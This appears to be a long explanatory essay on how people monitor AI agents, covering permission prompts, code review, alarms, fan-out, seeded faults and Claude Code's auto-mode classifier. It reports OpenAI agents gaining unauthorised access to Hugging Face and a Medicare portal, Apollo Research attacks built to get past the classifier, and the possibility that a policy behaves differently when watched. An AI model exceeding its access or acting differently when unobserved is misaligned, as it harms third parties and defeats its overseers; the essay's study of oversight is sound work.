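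Anthropic has more direct evidence from a test of 1,053 paid professional testers. A research company gave them coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

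If the testers refused 3% of harmless commands, the rate at which users refuse prompts in general, signal detection theory gives a sensitivity of about 0.8 and a criterion of about 1.5. The low sensitivity would mean they were poor at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones, and the high criterion would mean they needed a lot of evidence before refusing. Habit alone would mainly raise the criterion, so the low sensitivity suggests that many testers didn't read the command or didn't understand it.

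Real users might do better than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. They might also do worse, because the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. The drop from 17% to 5% compares different people, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. If people who click quickly get through more prompts, some of the drop would come from differences between people rather than from how long they had been working. Anthropic published the test to support replacing manual approval with the classifier, so it would be valuable for an independent group to repeat it.

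Developers who review an agent's code carefully may not be more careful when approving its actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). This association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier use could have made them more likely both to hear of incidents and to approve without close review. All these figures are self-reported.

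### Reviewing the code afterwards

A developer can let an agent run without interruption and still check its work before it goes into use. Software teams usually do this through pull requests, proposed changes that a colleague reviews before someone merges them into the shared code. These reviews leave detailed records of how much people check as agents produce more code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 each active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

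| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, and the share with no human review rose from 11% to 32%. As a result, roughly nine times as many changes went through without human review.

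The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have spread the same amount of detailed review over more code, rather than become careless. This suggests that limited time explains the change at least as much as growing trust does.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that the share misses many defects and is a poor measure of how easy the code will be to maintain. Someone also has to notice a problem before a change is reversed, so less checking could keep the share low. The company had unusually favourable conditions, including unlimited access to AI tools, so output may have grown less at other companies.

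Elsewhere, people have not always reviewed AI-written code less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares pull requests at 224 organisations. Those with traceable use of AI typically had a human review rate 8.1 percentage points lower than the rest, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the data by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may explain the gap.

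Reviewers may also approve agents' work more readily as they gain experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in open-source projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The size of the pull requests hardly changed, and the approval rate for code written by people fell over the same months.

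Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation. They argue that a reviewer who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely. This doesn't follow, because a reviewer with good reason to expect fewer faults should spend less effort looking for them, and better code gives a reviewer less to comment on. They acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality, and that approving more would be rational if the agents had improved.

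### Whether users notice an agent's errors

Researchers can use experiments to answer questions that these logs leave open, because in an experiment they know where the errors are. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the provided checks in two, and passed them despite a defect in the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

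They fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. The rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%, so a different choice of defects could have given a very different average. Skill with Python helped, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

The rarity of defects can't explain these misses, since four of every six tasks had a defect of some kind. People at work may go much longer without finding one, so the models discussed earlier predict a lower detection rate there. However, people at work also know their own code better and have more reason to care about it.

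A visible failure seemed to make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came straight after one that had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. If the effect is real, people using an agent that rarely fails visibly get fewer reminders to check its work.

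People also miss errors when an agent operates a web browser for them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies. In the first, 12 employees of a large technology company ran several tasks at once and could watch, correct or take over from the agent. Person and agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe lists, and ten of twelve answers about the savings from an aquarium pass. In the failed pizza order, the participant read and believed the agent's log, which showed three items added to the basket, but the basket in the browser held only two.

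The researchers then designed an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but barely changed how often they correctly judged whether an answer was right. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people using the original interface. With so few participants, the test could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

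It is also hard to tell from the outside who is checking properly. In the programming experiment, neither eye movements nor heart and breathing measurements reliably separated the tasks where people fixed the defect from those where they missed it. Time did differ. Tasks where people fixed the defect took 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 where they missed it, though the longer figure includes the time spent on the repair. Participants who fixed the defect also went without typing for 62% of the task, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that they may have been reading or thinking. An employer who judged attention by keyboard activity could therefore mistake careful checking for inattention.

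## Where do these models fail for AI policies?

The models in the earlier sections grew out of work on dials, control rooms, aircraft and robot arms. They rely on six assumptions that suit the test car but not every AI agent:

1. A fault shows before it does harm.
2. The monitor can tell a good action from a bad one.
3. The process is slow enough to interrupt.
4. The monitor has one process to watch.
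5. Faults occur at a stable rate.
6. Faults don't depend on whether anyone is watching.

An agent can break one of these while the others still hold, and each failure affects a different part of the models.

### Harm that comes before the warning

An expert monitoring a drifting car gets some warning, because the gap between the car and the edge of the road shrinks. If the car has two metres to spare and drifts at half a metre a second, the expert has four seconds to notice and steer.

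A command that permanently deletes a database does its harm as soon as it runs. In the earlier inspection example, a monitor who looked every four minutes caught every fault, because each one stayed correctable for four minutes. The deletion can't be corrected, so a monitor can't catch it in time however often they look. They can prevent it only by predicting it, for example from a plan that the agent has displayed.

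A subtle error in a long document causes the opposite problem. Suppose an agent writes a 60-page report and puts the wrong year's sales figure on page 40. The harm may come weeks later, when a manager relies on the figure, so there is plenty of time to correct it. But a wrong figure looks just like a right one, so someone watching the text appear would notice nothing unusual. The extra time helps only if somebody checks the figure against its source.

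Signs of progress can also mislead. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that approaches its target quickly but is driving into a dead end and will have to back out. A monitor who judges progress by distance to the target would see no reason to step in.

The inspection model still applies to the document if it accounts for the low chance that any one look reveals the error. The gating rule still describes the monitor's choice in the deletion case, but x has to include a prediction of what the agent will do next.

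### Control, oversight and the time to discovery

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight, which people often call by the same name. Control happens before or during operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, repair them or give people a reason to avoid them. For example, software that keeps an agent away from a database is control, as is a person who halts the agent before it deletes anything, while reading the log the next morning is oversight.

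Watching in real time falls between the two. Manheim and Homewood call it "active oversight" and note that oversight can prevent a failure only by triggering some form of control. Someone who watches an agent but has no stop button has oversight but no control.

Oversight after the event can be enough if someone can easily undo the harm. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a bank that discovers a fraud in time to reverse the payment. This depends on discovering the problem quickly, and two incidents in 2026 show how long that can take with AI agents. In one, agents run by OpenAI gained unauthorised access to the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In the other, OpenAI agents gained unauthorised access to the computers of the Australian agency that runs a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

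| | Unauthorised access | OpenAI found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 7 to 9 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 54 days |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI, which noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the breach a day later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the Medicare access to the early hours of 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. The discovery date comes from Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

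The length of the delay depends on which event counts as the first fault. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the start of the attack to 9 July, which makes the first delay 11 days. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that, according to the company, the behaviour behind the breach had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. If that behaviour was the first fault, the delay was over two months.

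Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, so the company that the agents attacked knew about it before the company that ran them. By 20 July the access had been over for a week, so stopping the agents could no longer prevent it. Information Age reports that OpenAI found the Medicare access in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Delays found this way make detection look better than it is, because faults that the review missed have no discovery date and so don't appear in the table.

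The Australian agency waited even longer. OpenAI emailed it on 10 September, 30 days after the discovery, and the agency's staff read the email about a day and a half later. OpenAI's head of strategy has since told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company now uses real-time alarms. According to Infobae, he said they allowed OpenAI to tell the New South Wales government about another unauthorised access within 48 hours. In the Medicare case, OpenAI sent the email 84 days after the access. The improvement is large if the account is accurate, but one success doesn't show what share of such events the alarms catch.

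Both incidents involved agents in OpenAI's own training and evaluation runs. The delays therefore show how well a developer was watching its experiments, but they are weak evidence of how quickly employees notice faults in the agents they use at work.

### A policy that knows more than its monitor

A monitor's sensitivity, d′, depends on which faults the process makes as well as on the monitor, so it can fall while the monitor's knowledge stays the same.

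Suppose an agent answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, 900 easy and 100 hard, about whether contract clauses comply with a regulation. A person monitoring the agent works out their own answer to each question and steps in whenever the agent's answer differs. They get 98% of the easy questions right, but only 55% of the hard ones. An early version of the agent gets 10% of each kind wrong. A later version gets none of the easy questions wrong and 20% of the hard ones.

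| | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | 100 | 20 |
| Faults caught | 94% | 55% |
| Sound answers wrongly challenged | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Interventions that are correct | 62% | 17% |

Sensitivity nearly halves because the remaining faults are all in questions the monitor also finds hard. Training that removes the visible faults first would have a similar effect.

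The monitor's corrections can also start to do harm as the agent improves. If the monitor's answer always replaces the agent's, 93.7% of the final answers are right with either version of the agent. That is better than the 90% the early version gets right by itself, but worse than the later version's 98%. With the later version, the monitor would do better to step in only when very sure, though this would let more of the remaining faults through.

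The example assumes that the monitor reaches an answer independently. In practice, monitors usually read the agent's answer first, often with an explanation. Hallsworth argues in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* that language models' fluent explanations and apparent self-checks encourage people to relax. On this view, the apparent self-checking is new, though older machines also gave misleading signals. Hallsworth mentions the valve indicator at Three Mile Island, which showed "closed" when the valve was stuck open.

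In signal detection theory, if explanations make right and wrong answers look better by the same amount, both bell curves shift together and sensitivity stays the same. For a monitor with a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 0, a shift of one standard deviation cuts the hit rate (the share of faults caught) from 84% to 50% and the false-alarm rate from 16% to 2%. If explanations are more persuasive when the agent is wrong, sensitivity falls as well. Hallsworth doesn't measure either effect.

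Manheim and Homewood argue that people can't meaningfully oversee a language model's changes to complex software in real time, because even the developers often don't understand what a change will do. They suggest tests or formal proofs instead. Their argument is strongest for large systems that no single person understands. But in an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people also missed most of the hidden defects in small programs, even though they had time to inspect the code.

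People can still judge whether an agent has stayed within its limits, much as Bainbridge's operators could judge a computer's decisions at a "meta-level". For example, someone who can't follow a mathematical proof can still see that the agent emailed a client without permission.

### An agent that outruns its monitor

A monitor needs time to notice a fault and more time to stop the process. Meanwhile the agent keeps working:

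actions before it stops = actions per second × (noticing time + stopping time)

Suppose an agent tidying a shared drive starts deleting files from the wrong folder, which holds 50. The user takes eight seconds to realise what is happening and two seconds to find and press the stop button.

| Deletions per minute | Files lost in 10 seconds | Files saved |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 49 |
| 60 | 10 | 40 |
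| 600 | 50 | 0 |

At the highest speed, the folder is empty after five seconds, before the user notices anything. Even a user who recognised the fault instantly would need about half a second to press the button and would lose about five files.

Manheim and Homewood use a car's fuel injection as an example of a system that runs too fast for a person to supervise in real time. Engineers control it by programming fixed limits. This works because they can specify in advance everything the system should and shouldn't do, which is much harder for an agent that does general office work.

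A built-in delay can give the monitor time to act, but only if they look early enough. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tested simulated military drones, some of which armed and fired their weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. An operator who needs ten seconds to judge and veto an action has to look within the first 20. Someone who looks every two minutes would catch only one action in six in time.

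### Several agents at once

People who run several agents have to divide their attention between them. Olsen and Goodrich call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively the fan-out:

fan-out = unattended running time / attention time + 1

If an agent can run for nine minutes before it needs three minutes of attention, the fan-out is 9/3 + 1 = 4. The person spends three minutes on each of the four agents in turn. When they finish with the fourth, the first has just used up its nine minutes.

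This works only if the agents need help in turn. Suppose instead that nine and three minutes are averages, and the times vary at random. A standard queueing model (with exponentially distributed times) then predicts that an agent waits 3.1 minutes on average before the person gets to it. Each agent works unattended 60% of the time instead of 75%. The person has nothing to do 21% of the time, when all four agents are running well, but at other times several agents need help at once.

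The robot in Olsen and Goodrich's main example stops at an obstacle and waits for instructions, so a delay only wastes time. An AI agent may keep working after a fault, and then the delay also adds to the damage.

Faults can also go unnoticed. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = unattended running time / (attention time + waiting time) + 1

If people take six minutes on average to notice a problem, the fan-out in the example drops to 9/(3 + 6) + 1 = 2.

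Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four drones, using one of four versions of the software. Including waiting times cut the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on the version. Even the version in which drones acted unless vetoed had a 36% cut. Problems that the operator hadn't noticed accounted for 63% of the waiting time in easier sessions and 72% in harder ones. These figures exclude problems that waited while the operator was busy with another task. One version warned of future busy periods and suggested schedule changes. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked current problems.

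Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. The corrected formula is also easy to misread. Waiting reduces the number of drones that the operator can keep working acceptably. It doesn't reduce the number they have time to serve, because a drone that nobody has noticed takes up none of the operator's attention.

False alarms also take up attention, and *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) points out that the original formula ignores them. If each agent raises one false alarm per cycle and the person takes a minute to dismiss it, attention time rises from three minutes to four and the fan-out drops from 4 to 3.25.

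A higher fan-out doesn't always mean more work gets done. Olsen and Goodrich note that people can leave a robot alone for longer if it simply moves more slowly. If the agents took 18 minutes instead of nine to do the same jobs, the fan-out would rise from 4 to 7, but the person would still start only one job every three minutes. A company that measures progress by the number of agents per employee could mistake this for an improvement.

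The formula is still useful as an upper limit, and Cummings and Mitchell intend even their corrected version to be used that way. There is less evidence on the limit for office work. Hallsworth reports a survey of 1,488 workers that suggests productivity may start to decline when people use four or more AI tools at once. The example's fan-out is also 4, but that is a coincidence, and using a tool isn't the same as supervising an agent.

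### A fault rate that changes

Monitors usually have to estimate the fault rate, λ, from experience, and the estimate can go out of date even if the machine stays the same. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that drives across a field until it meets a rock or a tree. The average time between stops gets shorter if the obstacles are denser, but it doesn't change if the field is larger and the density is the same. Similarly, an agent's fault rate may change on an unfamiliar kind of job, but it need not change on a longer job of a familiar kind. A new model version can change the rate even when the job is the same.

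In the earlier example, the process has one fault every 2,000 minutes and the monitor checks it every 20 minutes. If an update raises the rate to one fault every 20 minutes, the monitor should check every two minutes. Keeping the old interval would make the total cost about 5 a minute instead of 1.

They will soon find out if the faults are easy to see, because about 63% of looks will now follow at least one new fault. But if only one fault in ten is visible, the first visible one will take 200 minutes on average to appear, and about ten faults will have occurred by then.

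Olsen and Goodrich note that how long people leave a robot alone depends partly on their trust in it. Trust and ability may change at different speeds after an update, so usage logs are an unreliable way to estimate the new rate.

A change in how a system is used can also remove its human monitor. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car whose safety plan relies on someone in the car taking over if rain blocks the sensors. If the operator starts using it to transport children, who can't take over, the plan fails even though the car handles rain as well as before.

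The square-root rule still works after any change in the fault rate, but the monitor has to use a new λ, and the old version's record is weak evidence of what λ should be. A learned policy may also behave differently when someone is watching. If it does, its record under observation doesn't show how it behaves unobserved.

### Slow, reversible and familiar work

Many current uses of AI avoid most of these problems. When an agent drafts an email or edits code under version control, the user can undo its work and often knows enough to judge the result. Turns in Claude Code are usually short, so the user can often check one piece of work before the next begins. The earlier models need little change for work like this.

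Some uses may need no supervision. Manheim and Homewood say a text adventure game is arguably one, since the models behind it have their own safeguards and the game adds little risk. They also warn that developers can easily claim an application is harmless without thinking through what it might do.

A few of an agent's actions can account for most of the expected harm. Suppose 999 of its 1,000 actions are reversible, and a fault in any of them does 1 unit of harm. The other action is irreversible, and a fault in it does 2,000 units. If every action is equally likely to be faulty, the irreversible one accounts for about two-thirds of the expected harm.

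The same agent may also take both kinds of action in one session. A coding agent can edit a file that the user could easily restore, then run a command that overwrites a live customer database. After watching an hour of edits, the user may have learned to wait and see whether the agent corrects itself. That is sensible for file edits, but the database may be overwritten before the user steps in. Permissions also affect whether the user can correct a mistake in time. A user who lets the agent send its own emails loses the chance to correct them before they go out, even if the drafts are as good as before.

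## What keeps a monitor able to detect and intervene?

Someone who has watched an agent edit files for an hour without trouble may be the only safeguard when it starts editing the customer database. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) surveyed recommendations from automation research for keeping such a person effective. Around 70% or more of the studies recommended supporting the person's understanding or making better use of information from the surroundings. Fewer than 5% recommended avoiding the supervisory role altogether.

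Carmakers have mostly relied on reminders. Cabrall and colleagues describe a Tesla that first asked the driver to hold the steering wheel, started beeping 15 seconds later, and after 30 seconds began to slow down. This system detects hands on the wheel, not attention. In the track experiment described earlier, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road but didn't prevent the crashes.

### Alarms

An alarm lets a person do other work until it goes off. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, call a person in this role an alerted monitor. In their model, the alarm and the person each get a noisy reading of the process. The alarm goes off when its reading passes a threshold, and the person then inspects the process and decides whether the alarm was right.

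When faults are rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose one action in 1,000 is a fault, and the detector raises an alarm for 95% of faults and 5% of sound actions. In 100,000 actions, it raises alarms for 95 of the 100 faults and 4,995 of the 99,900 sound actions. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, are real.

According to Sorkin and Woods, designers usually choose the threshold that gives the best detection and false-alarm rates for the alarm alone. In their analysis, this setting isn't the best one for the alarm and the person together. An invented example shows one reason. The person has time to check 1,000 alarms in every 100,000 actions, chooses which to check at random if there are more, and recognises 90% of the real faults they check. Only the alarm's threshold changes between rows; its sensitivity stays at a d′ of 3.3.

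| Faults that set off the alarm | Number of alarms | Alarms that are real | Faults caught by alarm and person together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 of 100 | about 16,800 | 0.6% | 5 |
| 95 of 100 | 5,090 | 2% | 17 |
| 80 of 100 | about 800 | 10% | 72 |
| 50 of 100 | about 100 | 50% | 45 |

The pair catches four times as many faults with the third setting as with the second, even though the second has an error rate of only 5% for each kind of error. The right threshold depends on how busy the person is. Someone with time to check all 5,090 alarms would catch about 86 faults with the second setting, compared with 72 with the third.

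Sorkin and Woods also allow the alarm's input and the person's to be partly correlated. If both depend on the same faulty sensor, the person will tend to confirm the alarm's mistakes, so the check adds little.

People respond to how often an alarm is right. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once with help from an imperfect automated aid. For each 10-point rise in the percentage of alarms that were real, the rate at which people acted on an alarm without checking it rose by about 7 points, and the rate at which they checked it fell by about 5. The two rates were equal when about 70% of alarms were real, although the figures on checking come from only three articles. To reach 70%, the alarm in the example would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.04% instead of 5%.

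An alarm can also lose credibility because the process it monitors improves and real problems become rarer. In Schuler's experiment, 125 students tracked a moving target while an aid warned them of threats in photographs. For every group, the aid detected 80% of threats and gave a false alarm for 40% of the safe photographs. As a result, 67% of its alarms were real when half the trials contained a threat, but only 18% were real when a tenth of the trials did.

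Ignoring a weak alarm can be reasonable. Schuler describes a rule proposed by Yang, in which an alarm isn't worth checking unless

share of alarms that are real × (value of a catch + penalty for a miss) > cost of checking

If 2% of alarms are real, a person has to check about 50 alarms to find one real problem. Checking them all is worthwhile only if catching that problem matters more than the effort of 50 checks, which is probably true of a deleted database but not of a misspelled comment.

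A stricter threshold makes the alarm more credible but also makes it miss more faults, and the person has little chance of noticing the misses. With the third setting in the table, the alarm misses a fifth of faults, yet 99.98% of the time that it is silent, there is no fault.

An alarm that indicates how likely a fault is can avoid the need to choose a single threshold. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested such alarms with people who did a tracking task while monitoring a display of four numbers. They found that the alarms can help people divide their attention and don't necessarily add to their workload. In the example, the person could check the 800 strongest alarms first, then weaker ones if they had time.

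### Giving the task back

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether people monitor better after briefly doing the job themselves. Participants completed three half-hour sessions of a flight simulation, steering and managing fuel while an automatic system handled the engine task. One group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, people took over only if their monitoring so far had fallen below a set standard. The control groups had automation throughout.

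All the groups detected few automation failures during the first 40 minutes. After ten minutes of manual control, the two groups that had been given the task back detected significantly more. This improvement appeared in the later automated blocks, so it seems to have lasted longer than the single-connection model described earlier would predict. In that model, one automated block erases nearly all the gain from a manual one.

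Manual control could help because it refreshes people's knowledge of the gauges, reminds them that faults happen, or gives them a break from monitoring. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. An employer would want to know, because a reminder or a rest is cheaper than having people do the work by hand.

Participants in this experiment had to do the task manually for ten of the 90 minutes. Giving the task back only to people who need it reduces the manual work, but somebody then has to measure how well each person monitors, which is difficult when real failures are rare. Manual work also lowers quality where the machine does the job better than the person. If AI raises the adenoma detection rate by about eight percentage points, a hospital that switches it off for one colonoscopy in ten lowers its overall detection rate by about 0.8 points.

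Regular manual work may not be enough, either. The Polish endoscopists did almost half of their later colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate in those procedures still fell. If the AI caused that fall, frequent unaided practice didn't prevent it. However, their study measured how well they worked without AI, while the flight simulation measured how well people monitored a machine.

### Seeded faults

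Airports use seeded faults to test their baggage screeners. Threat image projection software inserts pre-recorded images of guns, knives or bombs into the X-ray images of real luggage. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this exposes screeners to threats more often, gives them feedback they rarely get from real threats, and lets airports measure their performance.

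People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* applies this earlier finding to baggage screening, where it is the basis of the argument for making threats more common. The finding is good evidence that prevalence matters, but only indirect evidence that projected threats help screeners find real ones. The evidence that feedback helps is also indirect, because it comes from research linking feedback to motivation and motivation to performance.

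Seeding raises the base rate of faults the monitor sees without changing the number of real faults. The ideal monitor from earlier has a d′ of 2 and considers one miss as bad as 100 false alarms. In 100,000 actions with 100 real faults, adding about 910 seeded faults would make one action in 100 a fault. If the monitor can't tell seeded faults from real ones and adjusts fully to the new rate, the results change as follows.

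| | No seeding | 910 seeded faults |
|---|---|---|
| Faults the monitor experiences | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Real faults caught | 44 of 100 | 84 of 100 |
| Sound actions stopped | about 1,600 | about 16,000 |

The monitor catches 40 more real faults but raises about 14,400 more false alarms, or 360 for each extra catch. By the monitor's own standard, an extra catch justifies only 100 false alarms. Seeding shifts the criterion about as much as persuading the monitor that a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. That weighting may well be right for an airport screening for bombs, but it probably isn't for a company whose agent occasionally misformats a spreadsheet.

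A hit rate measured with seeded faults applies only while the seeding continues, because the monitor's criterion for reporting a fault will drift back afterwards. If the seeded faults are easy to recognise, as when a gun projected onto the image of a suitcase looks pasted on, the monitor might also become more alert to the fakes without becoming more alert to real guns.

Seeding has to be safe as well. When Anthropic tested how often people refuse dangerous commands, it changed only the text that testers saw, so approving a command would not run anything dangerous. An employer could do the same with the prompts its staff see at work. Seeding is harder when people watch an agent that doesn't wait for permission, because the seeded action must appear to run but do no damage. Whoever runs the scheme must also label every seeded fault, or the agent's developers may count it against the agent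 or train on the correction.

### Consulting a person at random

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a way to use human judgment without continuous monitoring. Whenever the system would need a person's verdict, it predicts what the person would say if asked and acts on that prediction. In a small, randomly chosen fraction of cases (0.001% in his example), a person also reviews the decision and gives a verdict, perhaps long afterwards.

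The reviews therefore supply data for the predictions and show whether those predictions are accurate, rather than stopping bad actions directly. The system must not be able to foresee the coin flip that decides whether a person checks, or it could predict well only when someone was going to check. The person no longer has to notice anything unprompted, and can oversee thousands of machines by considering a few decisions carefully each day. Christiano argues for keeping the probability of a review above zero so that people stay in practice and the system has examples to learn from.

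The rarer faults are, the more actions a reviewer has to check to find one. If a share p of actions are faults and the reviewer recognises every fault they see, the chance of seeing at least one in n random reviews is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/p.

| Fault rate | Reviews for a 95% chance of seeing one | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 5 hours |
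| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 50,000 hours |

A reviewer who recognises only half of the faults needs twice as many reviews.

The method fails for rare catastrophes for another reason. If the system consults someone with probability q, an average of 1/q faults occur for each one a person reviews, no matter how rare faults are. With a probability of 0.001%, that is 100,000 faults. This may be acceptable if the fault is an email in the wrong folder, but not if it is a deleted database. To have a 95% chance that a person reviews the first catastrophic action before it happens, the system would have to consult someone about 95% of all actions and wait for each answer.

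Designers can instead have people review some kinds of actions more often than others. If 100 of an agent's 100,000 actions are irreversible, a person could review all 100 before they happen and a random few of the rest. This works as long as a program can recognise which actions are irreversible.

Christiano argues that a capable system can cope with the shortage of examples by predicting objections to things it has never seen anyone object to. For instance, a system that hears someone ask for boxes to be handled carefully should predict that the person would object to a plan to drop them. That seems plausible for an AI that understands people well. But random reviews can't confirm its predictions about catastrophes, because almost none of the reviews will involve one.

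### A classifier in place of prompts

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier replaces most permission prompts. The agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without a check, but the classifier reviews most other actions, such as shell commands, before they run. Anthropic's *permission modes* lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

Anthropic described the classifier in March 2026 as working in two stages. The first makes a fast yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking. The second reasons step by step, but only about actions that the first has flagged. The first stage is in effect an alarm, and the second takes the place of the alerted monitor. The first stage can have a low threshold because the second doesn't get tired.

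| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions by staff) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier catches 83% of those, about 17% of its blocks are correct. That is far better than the 2% in the alarm example, and after a false block, the agent usually only has to retry.

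The sample has only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The classifier may be worse at catching those.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which could mislead it into a bad decision. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

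Anthropic later compared auto mode with people. In the study of 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Auto mode missed 116 commands in total, so the testers caught about 5% of its misses, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. The testers therefore tended to miss the same commands as auto mode, which is the kind of correlation in Sorkin and Woods' model. Having the testers also review the commands that auto mode allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

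Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, perhaps to suit the job, and because a model graded the harm.

In another test, the safety company Apollo Research built attacks to get past the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so neither figure is an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work.

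The user still has to decide which servers and services the agent may treat as trusted, and judge whether its work is good. The classifier checks for dangerous actions, so it isn't designed to catch an edit that puts the wrong tax rate in an invoice. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, so the user gets the approval prompts back when the agent is stuck. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, 20 false blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average, so a session that reaches 20 blocks probably deserves a close look. But the user may not have judged a single command that day. Bainbridge described a similar situation, in which the operator takes over the hardest cases with the least practice.

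### Requests for help from the agent

An agent that asks for help when it is unsure saves the person from having to notice the problem. It should ask whenever

chance of a fault × harm from the fault > cost of the question

If asking a question does 1 unit of harm and a fault does 50, the agent should ask when the chance of a fault is above 2%. If the fault would do 2,000 units of harm, the agent should ask when the chance is above 0.05%.

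For this to work, the agent's estimates must be calibrated, so that about 2% of the actions it rates as 2% likely to be faults turn out to be faults. Most of the important decisions concern small probabilities, where calibration is hard to test. If the true fault rate is 0.05%, a tester needs about 6,000 actions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one fault.

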